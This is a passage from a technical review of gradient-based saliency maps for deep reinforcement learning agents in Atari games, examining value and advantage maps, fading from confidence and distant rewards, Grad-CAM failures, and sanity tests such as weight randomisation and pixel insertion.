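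share(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(ŝₙ, a)/∂oₜ‖₁ / Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∂Q(ŝₙ, a)/∂oᵢ‖₁

Here oₜ is the observation, ŝₙ is the memory's output at the last step n, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

In the fully visible games, the gradient was spread diffusely over the whole trajectory for every kind of memory and every task, even though the last observation is enough to choose well and the last third of the trajectory should therefore account for all of the gradient. Unfamiliar observations could also disturb an agent's choices long afterwards, which suggests that old observations did affect behaviour. A map of the current frame can therefore leave out a lot of influence even when that frame contains everything the agent needs.

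### Actions of nearly equal value

With plain gradients, as noted earlier, the value and advantage maps add up to the Q-value map:

∇Q(s, a) = ∇V(s) + ∇A(s, a)

The gradient of the state value V is the same for every action. If all advantages stay near 0 for similar observations, their gradients are small, and the map of every Q-value looks like the map of V. Suppose the gradient of V is (5, 2), and the advantages of left and right have gradients of (0.1, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2). The maps of the two Q-values are then (5.1, 1.8) and (4.9, 2.2). A viewer would struggle to tell them apart, even though only the difference between them affects which action the agent chooses. Such similar maps should be common in games where the agent can correct a poor move at the next step.

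Mapping the advantage instead removes the part shared by all actions. But if the advantage is defined as the Q-value minus the state value, an agent that always takes the best action has an advantage of 0 for every action it chooses, so the map is blank. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) avoided this by subtracting the mean Q-value of all actions.

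The two-stream network of Wang and colleagues (2015) also subtracts a mean, in this case the mean output of the advantage stream:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + (A(s, a) − mean of A over all actions)

Adding the same amount to every output of the advantage stream changes no Q-value, because the subtraction removes it. Training therefore does not determine this amount, which could vary with the observation. As a result, a gradient map of one raw output from the advantage stream may highlight parts of the screen that affect no decision. Taking the gradient after the subtraction avoids this.

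Some evidence supports the distinction between value and advantage. One of the Seaquest agents that Rosynski and colleagues examined never learned to surface for air. Its value map still marked the oxygen gauge, somewhat more than its advantage map did. This makes sense because an empty gauge predicts the end of the game, even for an agent that has not learned to refill it.

Huber and colleagues made a more systematic comparison with DQN agents for the Atari games Ms Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Breakout and Frostbite. They used an insertion test, which reveals the highest-scored pixels first and records how quickly the output recovers. One of the perturbation methods, SARFA, isolates changes that are specific to one action. When the test started from a black screen, SARFA did best in three of the four games for the advantage, but in none for the Q-value. The ranking changed when the test started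 from random noise. These results support treating the two outputs separately, but the researchers did not test gradient maps.

### Confident choices and continuous actions

An actor-critic agent with a fixed set of actions usually converts its raw scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. For two actions with logits z₁ and z₂, the gradient of the first action's probability p is

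∇p = p(1 − p) × ∇(z₁ − z₂)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the map of the probability should become about 250 times fainter as the agent becomes confident. It would be almost blank in the frames where the screen makes the agent nearly certain.

The logit z₁ does not have this factor, so its gradient may still be large. This may be why Greydanus and colleagues got sharper maps from logits, although theirs were perturbation maps. But adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a logit map may mark things that have no effect on the policy. The difference z₁ − z₂ avoids both problems.

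For continuous actions, such as how hard to contract a muscle, many agents draw the action a from a normal distribution. The network computes the mean μ(s), and the spread σ is often fixed. The log-probability and its gradient are

log π(a | s) = −(a − μ(s))² / (2σ²) + constant

∇ log π(a | s) = ((a − μ(s)) / σ²) × ∇μ(s)

The log-probability of the action taken is a poor choice of output to differentiate. Its gradient is 0 when the action a equals the mean μ(s), whatever the network has learned. For other actions, the sign of the map depends on whether the random draw was above or below the mean.

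The mean is a better choice. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) also uses it, but for a different reason, which is that any single continuous action has a probability of zero, so there is no probability to explain. The paper gives the example of asking how a pendulum's angular velocity affects the expected torque, but does not work through a continuous case.

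The mean has one component for each dimension of the action, and each component needs its own map. If the simulated arm's policy sets each muscle separately, each observation needs 26 maps. Adding the maps together would lose information, because an input that tightens one muscle and relaxes the opposing one has two scores that cancel out.

Some agents also pass the mean through a tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh is 1 − μ², where μ is its output, so a map at 99% of full force should be about 50 times fainter than one at zero force. Maps of a softmax probability also fade when the agent acts most decisively.

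### Rewards that arrive late

Consider an agent that will receive a single reward of 1 after d steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, its state value and the slope of that value are

V = 0.99ᵈ

dV/dd = ln(0.99) × 0.99ᵈ ≈ −0.01005 × 0.99ᵈ

| Steps to the reward | State value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | −0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.366 | −0.0037 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | −0.000066 |

The gradient for a pixel is this slope multiplied by the pixel's effect on the estimated distance. If that effect stays the same, the value map should be about 138 times fainter when the reward is 500 steps away than when it is 10 steps away. Scaling each frame separately hides this difference, but a shared scale for the whole video would show it. A distant reward could therefore produce the faint frames that Rosynski and colleagues attributed to less familiar states.

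Faintness matters because a trained network's errors can obscure the pattern, and there is no reason for these errors to shrink as the reward gets further away. Suppose they add random slopes of about 0.0001. Where a change in a pixel shifts the estimated distance by one step, the correct slope is 91 times as large as the errors at 10 steps from the reward, but only two thirds as large at 500. At that distance, scaling each frame separately would display the errors at full brightness. We should therefore expect noisier maps in CoinRun far from the coin than close to it.

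A single late reward also makes the maps of different actions look alike. If a step towards the goal has a Q-value of 0.99ᵈ, a step away adds two steps to the route and has a Q-value of 0.99ᵈ⁺², which is 98% as high. The gradients are in the same proportion, so scaling each map separately makes the two identical, even though only one action is right.

Frequent rewards should prevent most of the fading. If a reward arrives every ten steps, the state value is 0.99ᵈ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰), where d is the number of steps to the next reward and never exceeds 10. The slope varies by only about 10%. Value maps should therefore be steadier in Breakout than in CoinRun.

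How much the map fades with distance depends on the researcher's choice of discount factor and reward as well as on the game. With a discount factor of 0.999, the slope 10 steps away is only 1.6 times the slope 500 steps away. With no discounting and a penalty of 1 for each step, the value falls by 1 per step at any distance, so the map should not fade. Beylier and colleagues measured how reward design affects saliency in a custom version of Pong.

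Learned values may depart from this ideal. Wang and colleagues (2015) compared learned Q-values with exact ones in a maze of three connected corridors. With five actions, a two-stream network and an ordinary one learned about equally fast, but the ordinary network had larger errors when the researchers added actions that did nothing. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a blacked-out or randomised screen a higher value than the real one. Neither group checked the slopes, and a network can estimate a value well while getting its slope wrong. A direct test would compare learned and exact slopes at several distances from a reward.

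### The Shapley-value objection

Even a perfect map of the state value may not tell a developer why the agent performs well. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) made this objection in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, using a method from game theory that divides a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features of the observation, and a feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every possible order of learning the features.

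Their simplest example is a grid of four squares in two rows, with goals above the upper row. The features are the coordinates x and y. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching a goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. Moving north is always best, and its Q-value is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper. Someone who knows neither coordinate would predict the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not x is known, so the Shapley value of y is −0.5. But an agent that could not see y would still move north and get the same return, so y contributes nothing to its performance. A gradient has the same problem, because the Q-value rises by 1 for each step north.

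In Tic-Tac-Toe, by contrast, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the state value is 0 in every position and all its Shapley values are 0. A network that had learned this constant would also have a blank gradient map, even when the agent must stop the opponent from completing a line on the next move.

Beechey and colleagues proposed measuring performance directly. They hide some features in one state, let the agent act as it would on average across all states that match the remaining features, and record the return. This method gives scores of 0 throughout the small grid, and in Tic-Tac-Toe it gives the highest scores to the opponent's two marks.

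The objection is correct for maps of the state value or of a single Q-value, but weaker for maps of the difference between two actions' Q-values. In the grid, moving north is better than moving sideways by exactly 1 in both rows, so this difference has no slope. In Tic-Tac-Toe, blocking is better than any other move by 1 because of the opponent's two marks, so a map of the difference could highlight those marks. In both examples, the difference leads to the same conclusion as the performance measure.

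A faithful map of a policy can highlight features that have no effect on the return. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it does not. The map would highlight the sign, although both routes are equally short and the return is therefore the same either way.

Value maps can still be useful. Beechey and colleagues (2025) treat an agent's predictions as worth explaining, alongside its behaviour and outcomes. For example, if the Seaquest agent that never surfaced also never reacted to the oxygen gauge, hiding the gauge would not change its return, so the performance measure would score the gauge 0. The value map suggests that the network had nevertheless learned to read the gauge, so a developer could look for the fault in how the agent learned to act.

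The performance measure also takes a great deal of computation, because an exact calculation covers every subset of the features. A 4 by 4 version of Minesweeper has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets. Beechey and colleagues describe this game as close to the limit, and an Atari observation has 28,224 numbers. They outline an approximation by sampling, but it needs a model of which complete observations could match a partial one, and they leave testing it to later work.

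Their preferred way of hiding features also assigns importance to information that the agent does not use. In one of their examples, a car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. If the car's policy uses only the direction, the method still gives both features a score of 0.25 for the turn the car takes, because each distance on its route appears with only one direction and so predicts the turn. A plain gradient would give the distance a score of 0, which is more faithful to the network. The researchers describe an alternative that also gives 0, but it can present the agent with combinations of features that never occur in the environment.

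## Visual inspection across games

The most direct way to compare a method across games is to apply it to agents in each and look at the maps. Rosynski and colleagues did this in 2020 with six methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, and their own G1Grad-CAM and G2Grad-CAM. They chose Breakout as a simple game and Seaquest as a complex one. Two of their four agents had separate value and advantage streams, and the other two used the actor-critic method A3C. One agent of each type also had an LSTM, a memory layer that carries information from step to step.

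| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stream agent | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent two-stream agent | No | Yes |
| A3C agent | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent A3C agent | No | Yes |

This gives six pairs of agent and game. To keep the methods comparable, the researchers mapped the same moment of play with each one.

A highlight counted as stable if it was visible on most frames of a video, and unstable if it appeared only on every fourth or fifth frame or less often. A correct map can be unstable by this standard. In Enduro, for example, the advantage map should be nearly blank until a car is close, so it would count as unstable on an empty road. A constant highlight on the score display would count as stable even if the network did not use the score.

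### Findings by game

| Method | Breakout | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Noisy, but marks the place where the ball breaks through the wall | Noisy, but marks divers and the oxygen gauge for the best agent |
| Guided backpropagation | Marks the ball clearly, the paddle faintly, and the breakthrough point | Marks the submarine strongly, and also fish, divers and the gauge |
| Grad-CAM | Marks the ball and paddle, but misses the breakthrough point | Marks the submarine and fish, but misses the gauge and collected divers |
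| G1Grad-CAM | Clearest of all for the two-stream agent; marks only the ball for the A3C agent | Blank for the best agent, poor for the two-stream agent |
| Guided Grad-CAM and G2Grad-CAM | Unstable | Unstable |

Guided backpropagation gave the most stable results overall. In Breakout, it marked the point where the ball could break through the top row of bricks. A ball that gets through bounces between the bricks and the ceiling and earns many points. The value map emphasised this point more than the advantage map did, while the advantage map gave slightly more weight to the paddle. We would expect this from the definitions, because a nearly finished gap in the bricks makes reward likely whatever the agent does next, while the paddle's position affects which move is best now. But the paddle was faint in all these maps and visible only after long training.

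Grad-CAM showed the paddle better. G1Grad-CAM was better still for the two-stream agent, showing the ball and paddle together with their earlier positions.

In Seaquest, the recurrent two-stream agent scored highest, with 9,521 points. Guided backpropagation marked nearly everything a player would name as important, including the divers on board when the submarine had all six and could surface for a bonus. G1Grad-CAM showed nothing for this agent throughout the video.

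The combined methods failed mainly because Grad-CAM maps were often inverted, with positive scores for the background and 0 for the objects, so the multiplication removed the objects. An inverted map may be a correct result of the Grad-CAM formula. Suppose one feature map has a value of 3 at a shark and a weight of −1, because sharks lower the output. Another has a value of 2 on open water and a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum is −3 at the shark and 1 on the water. The final ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so the map highlights the water, although the shark has more influence. But this doesn't explain why Rosynski and colleagues saw more inverted maps with less well-trained agents.

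For the A3C agent, whether the maps came from the actor or the critic mattered more than the game. The actor's plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps were invisible in both games, and in Breakout the researchers had to multiply them by 250 to see anything. The critic's maps needed no such scaling. If the researchers differentiated the action probabilities, the softmax formula predicts such faint maps for the actor when the agent is confident. Grad-CAM produced visible maps for the actor, although the one for Breakout was inverted.

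### Finding faults in the network

Rosynski and colleagues used guided backpropagation to find several faults, including the two programming errors in the value stream described earlier. Another fault arose when they built the recurrent A3C agent with bidirectional layers, which process a sequence both forwards and backwards. The agent did not learn, and its map was blank. Because a gradient method can start from any layer, the researchers mapped the layers one by one. The first three had begun to learn, but the bidirectional layers and those after them had not. When the researchers replaced the bidirectional layers with ordinary LSTMs, the higher layers began to learn immediately.

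This is strong evidence that the maps can help a developer, because they pointed to particular layers and replacing those layers solved the problem. However, the picture may not have been necessary. The output gradients were also 0 when the researchers printed them, so printing the size of the gradient at each layer would probably have revealed the same fault. A picture was more useful for the two-stream agent, where it showed that the program was stacking the frames wrongly.

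The maps also seemed to reveal a weakness in how two of the Seaquest agents played. Both stayed at one depth, turning left and right to shoot whatever appeared. Guided backpropagation highlighted the fish at that depth strongly and the others hardly at all. Rosynski and colleagues concluded that the agents had memorised a behaviour and would cope badly if the game changed. The claim of memorisation is doubtful, because strong highlights on nearby fish suggest that the agents were reacting to those fish. It is plausible that the agents would cope badly with a changed game, but the researchers did not test this. Anyone watching the agents play could also have seen, without the maps, that they never left that depth.

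### Detecting learning before the rewards rise

An agent that explores at random earns random rewards, so early in training the score is a poor guide to whether the network is learning. Rosynski and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the recurrent two-stream agent after 325 episodes, or about 250,000 steps, 75% of them random actions. The final version had trained for over 5,300 episodes and about 13 million steps. On the early copy, G1Grad-CAM gave the clearest maps of all the methods, highlighting the fish, the submarine and the number of lives left. Learning became visible in the rewards only around episode 1,500, after two days of training. The researchers claimed that G1Grad-CAM can detect learning up to five times faster; the episode counts here give a factor of 4.6.

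This claim is much weaker than it seems because it rests on one saved copy of the network from one training run, with no map from before training for comparison. Even random filters respond to bright objects on a plain background, so the fish might have stood out before training began. A parameter randomisation test could check this.

More seriously, G1Grad-CAM went blank for the fully trained version of the same agent. A developer who took highlights as a sign of learning would have concluded that the best agent in the study had learned nothing. For the faulty A3C agent, however, a blank guided backpropagation map did mean that the higher layers were not learning.

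### The missing link to the chosen action

As mentioned earlier, Rosynski and colleagues found no visible link between their Grad-CAM maps and the chosen action. The same was true of G1Grad-CAM.

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, found a similar result in BeamRider, a shooting game in which the player has three torpedoes and fires them by pressing up. They applied Grad-CAM to the actor of an A3C agent. Over 300 frames in which they left the torpedoes unused, the agent chose an upward action 219 times, left with fire 67 times and something else 14 times. The Grad-CAM map stayed focused on the torpedo display even when the agent did not choose to fire a torpedo.

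The averaging within Grad-CAM discussed earlier is one possible cause, and the choice of output is another. Wang and colleagues found that a value-based agent's Q-values for the best and second-best actions in Seaquest differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. The gap is less than 0.3% of the state value, so maps of the two Q-values could easily look identical. Mapping the difference between the two Q-values would have been a fairer test.

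### What the design can support

Only the two-stream agent and the A3C agent played both games, and the two-stream agent was well trained in Breakout but not in Seaquest. A difference between its maps for the two games could therefore come from the game or from the quality of training. The best agent played only Seaquest, so it can't help separate these two causes.

Even the best Seaquest agent in the 2020 study was not strong by the standards of the time. It scored 9,521 points, about 23% of the 42,055 that Wang and colleagues list for a human player, although the test conditions differed. They also list 5,861 for the standard DQN and 50,254 for their own two-stream network. In Breakout, the standard DQN scored 385.5 and the human 30.5. Because the same method can produce an excellent player in one game and a poor one in the other, a fair comparison of maps would have to match the agents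 for skill as well as design.

The two games also differ in many ways, including the number of actions, the number of objects and the delay before the largest rewards. Even if the maps differed clearly, we could not tell from them which of these properties was the cause.

Some findings hold up despite this. Plain gradients were noisy for every agent in both games. The contrast in the maps between the paddle's faint highlight in Breakout and the submarine's strong one in Seaquest is also fairly secure. Rosynski and colleagues found that highlights grow stronger with training, so the poorer training in Seaquest should have weakened the submarine's highlight. The A3C agent also fits the pattern, since its critic's guided backpropagation maps centred on the ball in Breakout but included the submarine in Seaquest. We don't know whether the contrast reflects the method or what the networks had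 learned to use.

Poor training probably doesn't explain why Grad-CAM failed to show the oxygen gauge, because the same failure occurred with the best agent, which surfaced when its oxygen ran out. The programming faults are the best-supported findings, since the code confirmed them.

The evidence does not support G1Grad-CAM as a general tool, because its results changed with the agent, the game and the stage of training. Guided backpropagation is preferable only if the goal is a steady picture with many recognisable objects. Visual inspection can't settle whether guided backpropagation behaves like an edge detector, although the researchers believed they had shown that it does not.

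### Plain gradients and perturbation maps side by side

Greydanus and colleagues had already reported a similar problem in a 2017 workshop paper on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They found gradient maps hard to interpret when viewed over entire games, which led them to develop their blurring method. As evidence, they showed plain gradient maps of an actor-critic agent next to their own perturbation maps. The gradient maps look scattered, while the perturbation maps form compact patches around objects. They reported no measurements for this comparison and did not break it down by game.

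Part of the difference in appearance comes from how the maps were made. Perturbation maps enlarged from a coarse grid of scores look smooth even if the network's response is not, while a gradient map has a separate score for every pixel. Smoothing the gradient map to the same resolution would have made the comparison fairer.

Rosynski and colleagues presented their results as a correction of this earlier work. The two studies conflict less than that suggests, because the published side-by-side images used the plain gradient, which both groups found noisy. The groups disagree about guided backpropagation, which those images do not show.

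In the 2018 version of their paper, Greydanus and colleagues used a clearer map to check their explanation of how a Pong agent won. The agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But as the agent lined up the shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle and did not highlight the ball. They concluded that the agent was carrying out a precise series of actions that exploited a predictable game.

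The map doesn't establish this, because the agent had an LSTM and the method blurred only the current frame. An agent that had followed the ball on earlier frames could predict its position from memory, so blurring the ball for one frame would change little. In a separate test, the researchers reduced the contents of the memory by 1%, which affected the agent most just before the ball reached the paddle. They called this result preliminary, and it fits the alternative explanation as well as theirs.

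They also ran one test in which they knew part of the answer. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the action an expert agent would choose, and trained networks to copy the expert. Control networks received random hints. After 3 million frames, they could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. The perturbation maps made the difference clear in all three games, because they marked the hint pixels only for the agents that could use them. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that this is the only case in which the earlier paper verified its maps. The test gives no information about gradient maps, and the hints were easier to identify than the many related objects of a normal game.

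### Checking highlights against values and behaviour

Researchers can interpret a gradient map more reliably when they compare it with other records of the same agent. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) did this in *Graying the black box* with some of the earliest gradient maps of DQN agents. They recorded 120,000 game states for each agent, grouped them by the activity of the network's last hidden layer, and displayed the gradient of the value prediction over each frame.

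In Breakout, the predicted value rose gradually as the agent dug its tunnel and was highest when the tunnel was complete, which shows that a network's value output can depend on the tunnel. Two unrelated methods later marked the tunnel in maps of this output. Rosynski and colleagues found that guided backpropagation marked the breakthrough point more strongly in the value stream, and Greydanus and colleagues' perturbation maps of the critic marked the tunnel for about 70 frames while the agent was digging. The value records support these maps only indirectly, because the agents were different.

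In Seaquest, a highlight reveals little about the agent without such records. Zahavy and colleagues show one frame in which the map highlights a diver that the agent is shooting at, one in which it highlights both a diver and an enemy, and one in which it misses the diver. A highlighted diver could mean that the agent wants to rescue the diver or that it has mistaken the diver for an enemy. The evidence suggests the second explanation, since the agent sometimes shot at divers and never collected more than two, and its value estimates did not rise when a diver was available.

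The same study found gradients on the score display in several games. A full game of Breakout has two identical screens of bricks, worth 448 points each, so they differ only in the score shown. Strong agents of the time stopped at around 450 points. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the networks had tied their predictions to the score and could not start over on the second screen, and they suggested training an agent without the score pixels. Some later studies could not have observed gradients on the score. Weitkamp and colleagues, for instance, cropped the frames, which removed the score in most games.

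Weitkamp and colleagues relied more on the maps alone. They compared a fully trained A3C agent with a less trained one in Pong and BeamRider, using frames from games that one of them had played. In Pong, the less trained agent's map followed the ball, while the fully trained agent appeared to ignore the ball most of the time. The fully trained agent's behaviour supports this interpretation of its map, because it repeated the same winning shot in every round after the first.

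Weitkamp and colleagues' Seaquest agent scored 1,749 points and died because it never surfaced. Its Grad-CAM map did not directly highlight the oxygen gauge, and they suggested that the agent had not connected the gauge with the end of the game. But Grad-CAM also did not highlight the gauge for Rosynski and colleagues' best agent, which did surface, although guided backpropagation did. The two studies used different layers and agents, but the comparison shows that the lack of a Grad-CAM highlight is weak evidence that an agent has not learned what the gauge means. Weitkamp and colleagues also mapped only the actor, and the critic might have learned what an empty gauge means even if the actor had not learned to respond to it.

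They reported some maps that made little sense. In Pong, some maps highlighted everything except the ball. In BeamRider, the maps highlighted the space next to the ships, and in Seaquest the highlights looked random. The authors suggested that the BeamRider agent might be calculating paths or safe places, and that the Seaquest agent might have no preference between actions. Explanations this flexible can make almost any map seem consistent with a sensible agent. The 2019 paper *Exploratory Not Explanatory* collected many such claims from the literature, including some about Breakout and Seaquest.

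A simpler explanation for the Pong maps may be the function ELU, which Weitkamp and colleagues used in place of Grad-CAM's final ReLU. ELU turns a negative number x into eˣ − 1 instead of 0. Suppose the weighted sum is −2 at the ball and 0 everywhere else. ReLU gives 0 everywhere, so the map is blank. ELU gives −0.86 at the ball and 0 elsewhere. If the program then rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, the ball gets 0 and the rest of the screen gets 1. The map highlights everything except the ball, even though only the ball has any influence.

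Grad-CAM remained in use for game agents. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) reports that in 2019 Joo and colleagues applied it to A3C agents in several Atari games and concluded that the maps would help experts more than the general public. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still includes it among the gradient-based methods. Some recent researchers rely less on a single method. Beylier and colleagues, for example, checked their results from layer-wise relevance propagation by repeating the analysis with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps.

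As of 2026, researchers still have no known correct answer against which to check a gradient visualisation of a trained agent. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program, and matched the original emulator's memory and screen exactly in 64 games. Researchers can now compare a gradient from the joystick to the screen with the console's known workings, but they can't make the same comparison for a neural network that has learned to play on it.

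## Computational tests that need no correct answer

A program can test a saliency map without a correct one to compare it with, by checking for a property that any faithful map should have. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change when a researcher erases that learning. If the map's highest-scored pixels matter most to the output, revealing them should restore the output quickly. Researchers developed these checks for image classifiers and later applied them to game agents. The results depend on the game and the details of the test as well as on the map.

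### Randomising the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the parameter randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The researcher makes a saliency map from the trained network, then replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and makes another map for the same input. In the cascading version, the researcher goes on to randomise each layer below in turn until no trained weights remain. In the independent version, the researcher randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others, which shows which layers the map depends on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes shuffling a layer's trained weights instead of drawing new ones.

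A program then measures how similar each new map is to the original. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the pixels' ranking by score in the two maps, and two measures of visual structure. If the maps stay similar, the method can't help a developer find out what the randomised layers had learned.

The two-input network from earlier shows how a method can fail. For Q_left = h₁ − 2h₂, the gradient is (−3, 3) and the guided backpropagation map is (1, 1). Suppose randomisation changes the output weights from 1 and −2 to 2 and −1. The gradient changes to (0, 3), but the guided map becomes (2, 2), which looks the same as (1, 1) once scaled. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal in both cases, so only h₁ contributes.

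Other random weights would change the guided map. Weights of −1 and 1, for example, give (2, −1). But a layer in a real network has hundreds of units, and about half of them get a positive weight in any random draw. If many units respond to the same bright shapes, the sum over one half looks much like the sum over the other.

Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers, including a large one that they randomised in 17 steps. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely did. They compared the two methods that failed the test to an edge detector. According to their code page, *sanity checks saliency*, an earlier version of the paper wrongly described guided backpropagation as completely invariant. Randomising the higher layers leaves its map unchanged, but randomising the lower layers distorts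 it, though the map still looks very similar to the input image.

The results for integrated gradients depended on the similarity measure. A bird in the image stayed recognisable after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation of the absolute scores also stayed high, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes by the input, so the input's shape stays visible even when the slopes are random. The effect was strongest for images with an empty background, such as handwritten digits, so we should also expect it in the many Atari games with similar backgrounds.

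Even the plain gradient can outline objects without any training. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with one filter of 3 by 3 weights, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The slope of the output l with respect to a pixel is

∂l/∂x = Σ aₖwₖ

Here k runs over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel, wₖ is the filter's weight for the pixel at that position, and aₖ is 1 if the ReLU is active there and 0 otherwise. In a uniform area all the aₖ are equal, so every pixel has the same slope. Near an edge the pattern of active positions changes, so the slope changes too. The gradients of an untrained network of this kind would therefore outline a ball on a black background. An Atari agent's later layers have different weights for different positions, which should make the outline noisier.

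A failed test shows that the map doesn't depend on the randomised weights, at least for the inputs tested. Passing shows much less, because a program could use the weights to generate a random number for every pixel, and that map would pass without explaining anything.

### The dispute over guided backpropagation

Rosynski and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the comparison with an edge detector does not seem to apply to game agents. However, they reported no parameter randomisation test. Their evidence was a visual comparison of maps from agents with different amounts of training. The clearest comparison was between the early and final copies of their best Seaquest agent. The early copy's guided backpropagation map had faint scores around the objects and looked much like its plain gradient map. In the final copy, strong positive scores covered the objects and negative scores surrounded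 them.

The change in the map during training shows that guided backpropagation depends on the weights in some way, because an edge detector's output would not have changed. The faulty networks that produced blank maps support the same limited conclusion, which Adebayo and colleagues accept in their correction. The remaining question is whether the map depends on the higher layers, which turn recognised objects into values for actions. Comparing an early and a late copy of the network can't answer it, because training changes all layers together and the visible change could have come entirely from the lower ones.

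Rosynski and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation resembles the Laplace operator, a standard edge filter. One version of this filter multiplies each pixel's value by 4 and subtracts the values of the four neighbouring pixels. For a single bright pixel of value 1 on a black background, it gives 4 at that pixel and −1 at each neighbour, which is the same pattern of positive scores surrounded by negative ones. They argued that guided backpropagation differs from an edge filter because it marks whole features, but a ball in an 84 by 84 frame covers only a few pixels, so marking its edges marks almost the whole ball.

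A better test would be to randomise only the output layer of the trained Seaquest agent, measure how much the guided maps change on a fixed set of frames, and then continue down through the lower layers. A researcher could also compare the maps with the output of an edge filter. Neither group reported doing this with a game agent. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their result doesn't settle the question for agents.

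### How the game can affect the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that Adebayo and colleagues may have blamed the method for a property of the task. Given an image of a handwritten digit, a trained network should use the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it because the image contains nothing else. The maps for both networks would then highlight the digit, even if the method were perfectly faithful.

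Their remedy was to average the difference between the maps over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ Pr(t | x) × (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′))

S(x; Mₜ) is the map for input x from a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map from an untrained network. The difference between them is averaged over tasks, with each task weighted by Pr(t | x), the probability that x came from task t. In one experiment, the first task was to name a digit, and the second was to tell whether the bottom half of the image was missing, which was true half the time. If both tasks are equally common, a complete digit comes from the first task with probability 2/3 and from the second with probability 1/3. Guided backpropagation gave a difference of about zero on the first task and a clear difference D on the second, so the average is about D/3.

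Yona and Greenfeld also paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the photograph that belonged to a chosen group of classes. The guided maps marked both photographs before training and only the relevant one afterwards. The plain gradient gave the same result, so both methods passed. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to rank the two methods.

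This is a good reason not to reject guided backpropagation over a failure on digits. But their evidence consists of example maps, and they compared trained networks with fully random ones instead of randomising one layer at a time. So their results do not refute the finding that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the higher layers.

The same problem should affect tests on games. In Pong, the ball and both paddles matter and there is little else on the screen, so a faithful map of a trained agent could look like a map of an untrained one. Failing the test in Pong would therefore be weak evidence against a method. Seaquest should give a more informative test because it has many objects, and a trained agent might ignore some of them. A researcher who ran the test in both games could easily conclude that a method works only in Seaquest, even if it works equally well in both.

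### Inserting and deleting pixels

The insertion test checks whether a map ranks pixels correctly. It starts with every pixel set to a replacement value, such as black. The program then reveals the real pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the network's output after each step. A good ranking should make the output rise early, which gives a large area under the curve of these outputs. The deletion test starts from the real screen and removes the highest-scored pixels first, so a good ranking should make the output fall quickly and give a small area.

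The choice of replacement value can reverse the result. In the two-input network, the agent moves right because Q_right is 4. The gradient of Q_right is (3, 0), so only x₁ affects it locally, and a good map should rank x₁ first. The next table gives Q_right at the start, after the first input is revealed, and after both inputs are revealed.

| Replacement value | x₁ revealed first | Mean | x₂ revealed first | Mean |
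|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 1, 2, 4 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7, 4, 4 | 5.0 | 7, 7, 4 | 6.0 |

With a replacement value of 0, the better map scores higher. With a value of 2, the starting screen has a higher Q-value than the real one. Revealing x₁ immediately lowers the output to its correct level, which reduces the better map's score. The worse map scores higher because it delays this correction.

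An image classifier usually outputs a probability, so a high output means the network is confident. The test is harder to interpret for a value-based agent, because agents sometimes give a blacked-out or random screen a higher Q-value than the real one.

### Retraining after removal

Half-erased images are unlike any that a network was trained on, so its output may fall because the images are unfamiliar and not because information is missing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) summarises a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that addresses this by retraining. A program removes the highest-scored pixels from the images, a new network is trained on what is left, and the researcher compares its performance with that of a network trained after random removals. Several scoring methods did little better than random removal.

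However, the new network may solve the task with information the original never used. Suppose a Breakout agent reads the ball's position from the latest frame, and the program, following a faithful map, removes the ball from that frame. A new agent could score just as well by estimating the position from the three earlier frames, so the test would count against a correct map.

The removal itself can also reveal information. If the program always covers the ball with a grey patch, the patch shows the new agent where the ball is. A black patch on a black background would not reveal the ball's position, so the same test could be stricter in one game than in another.

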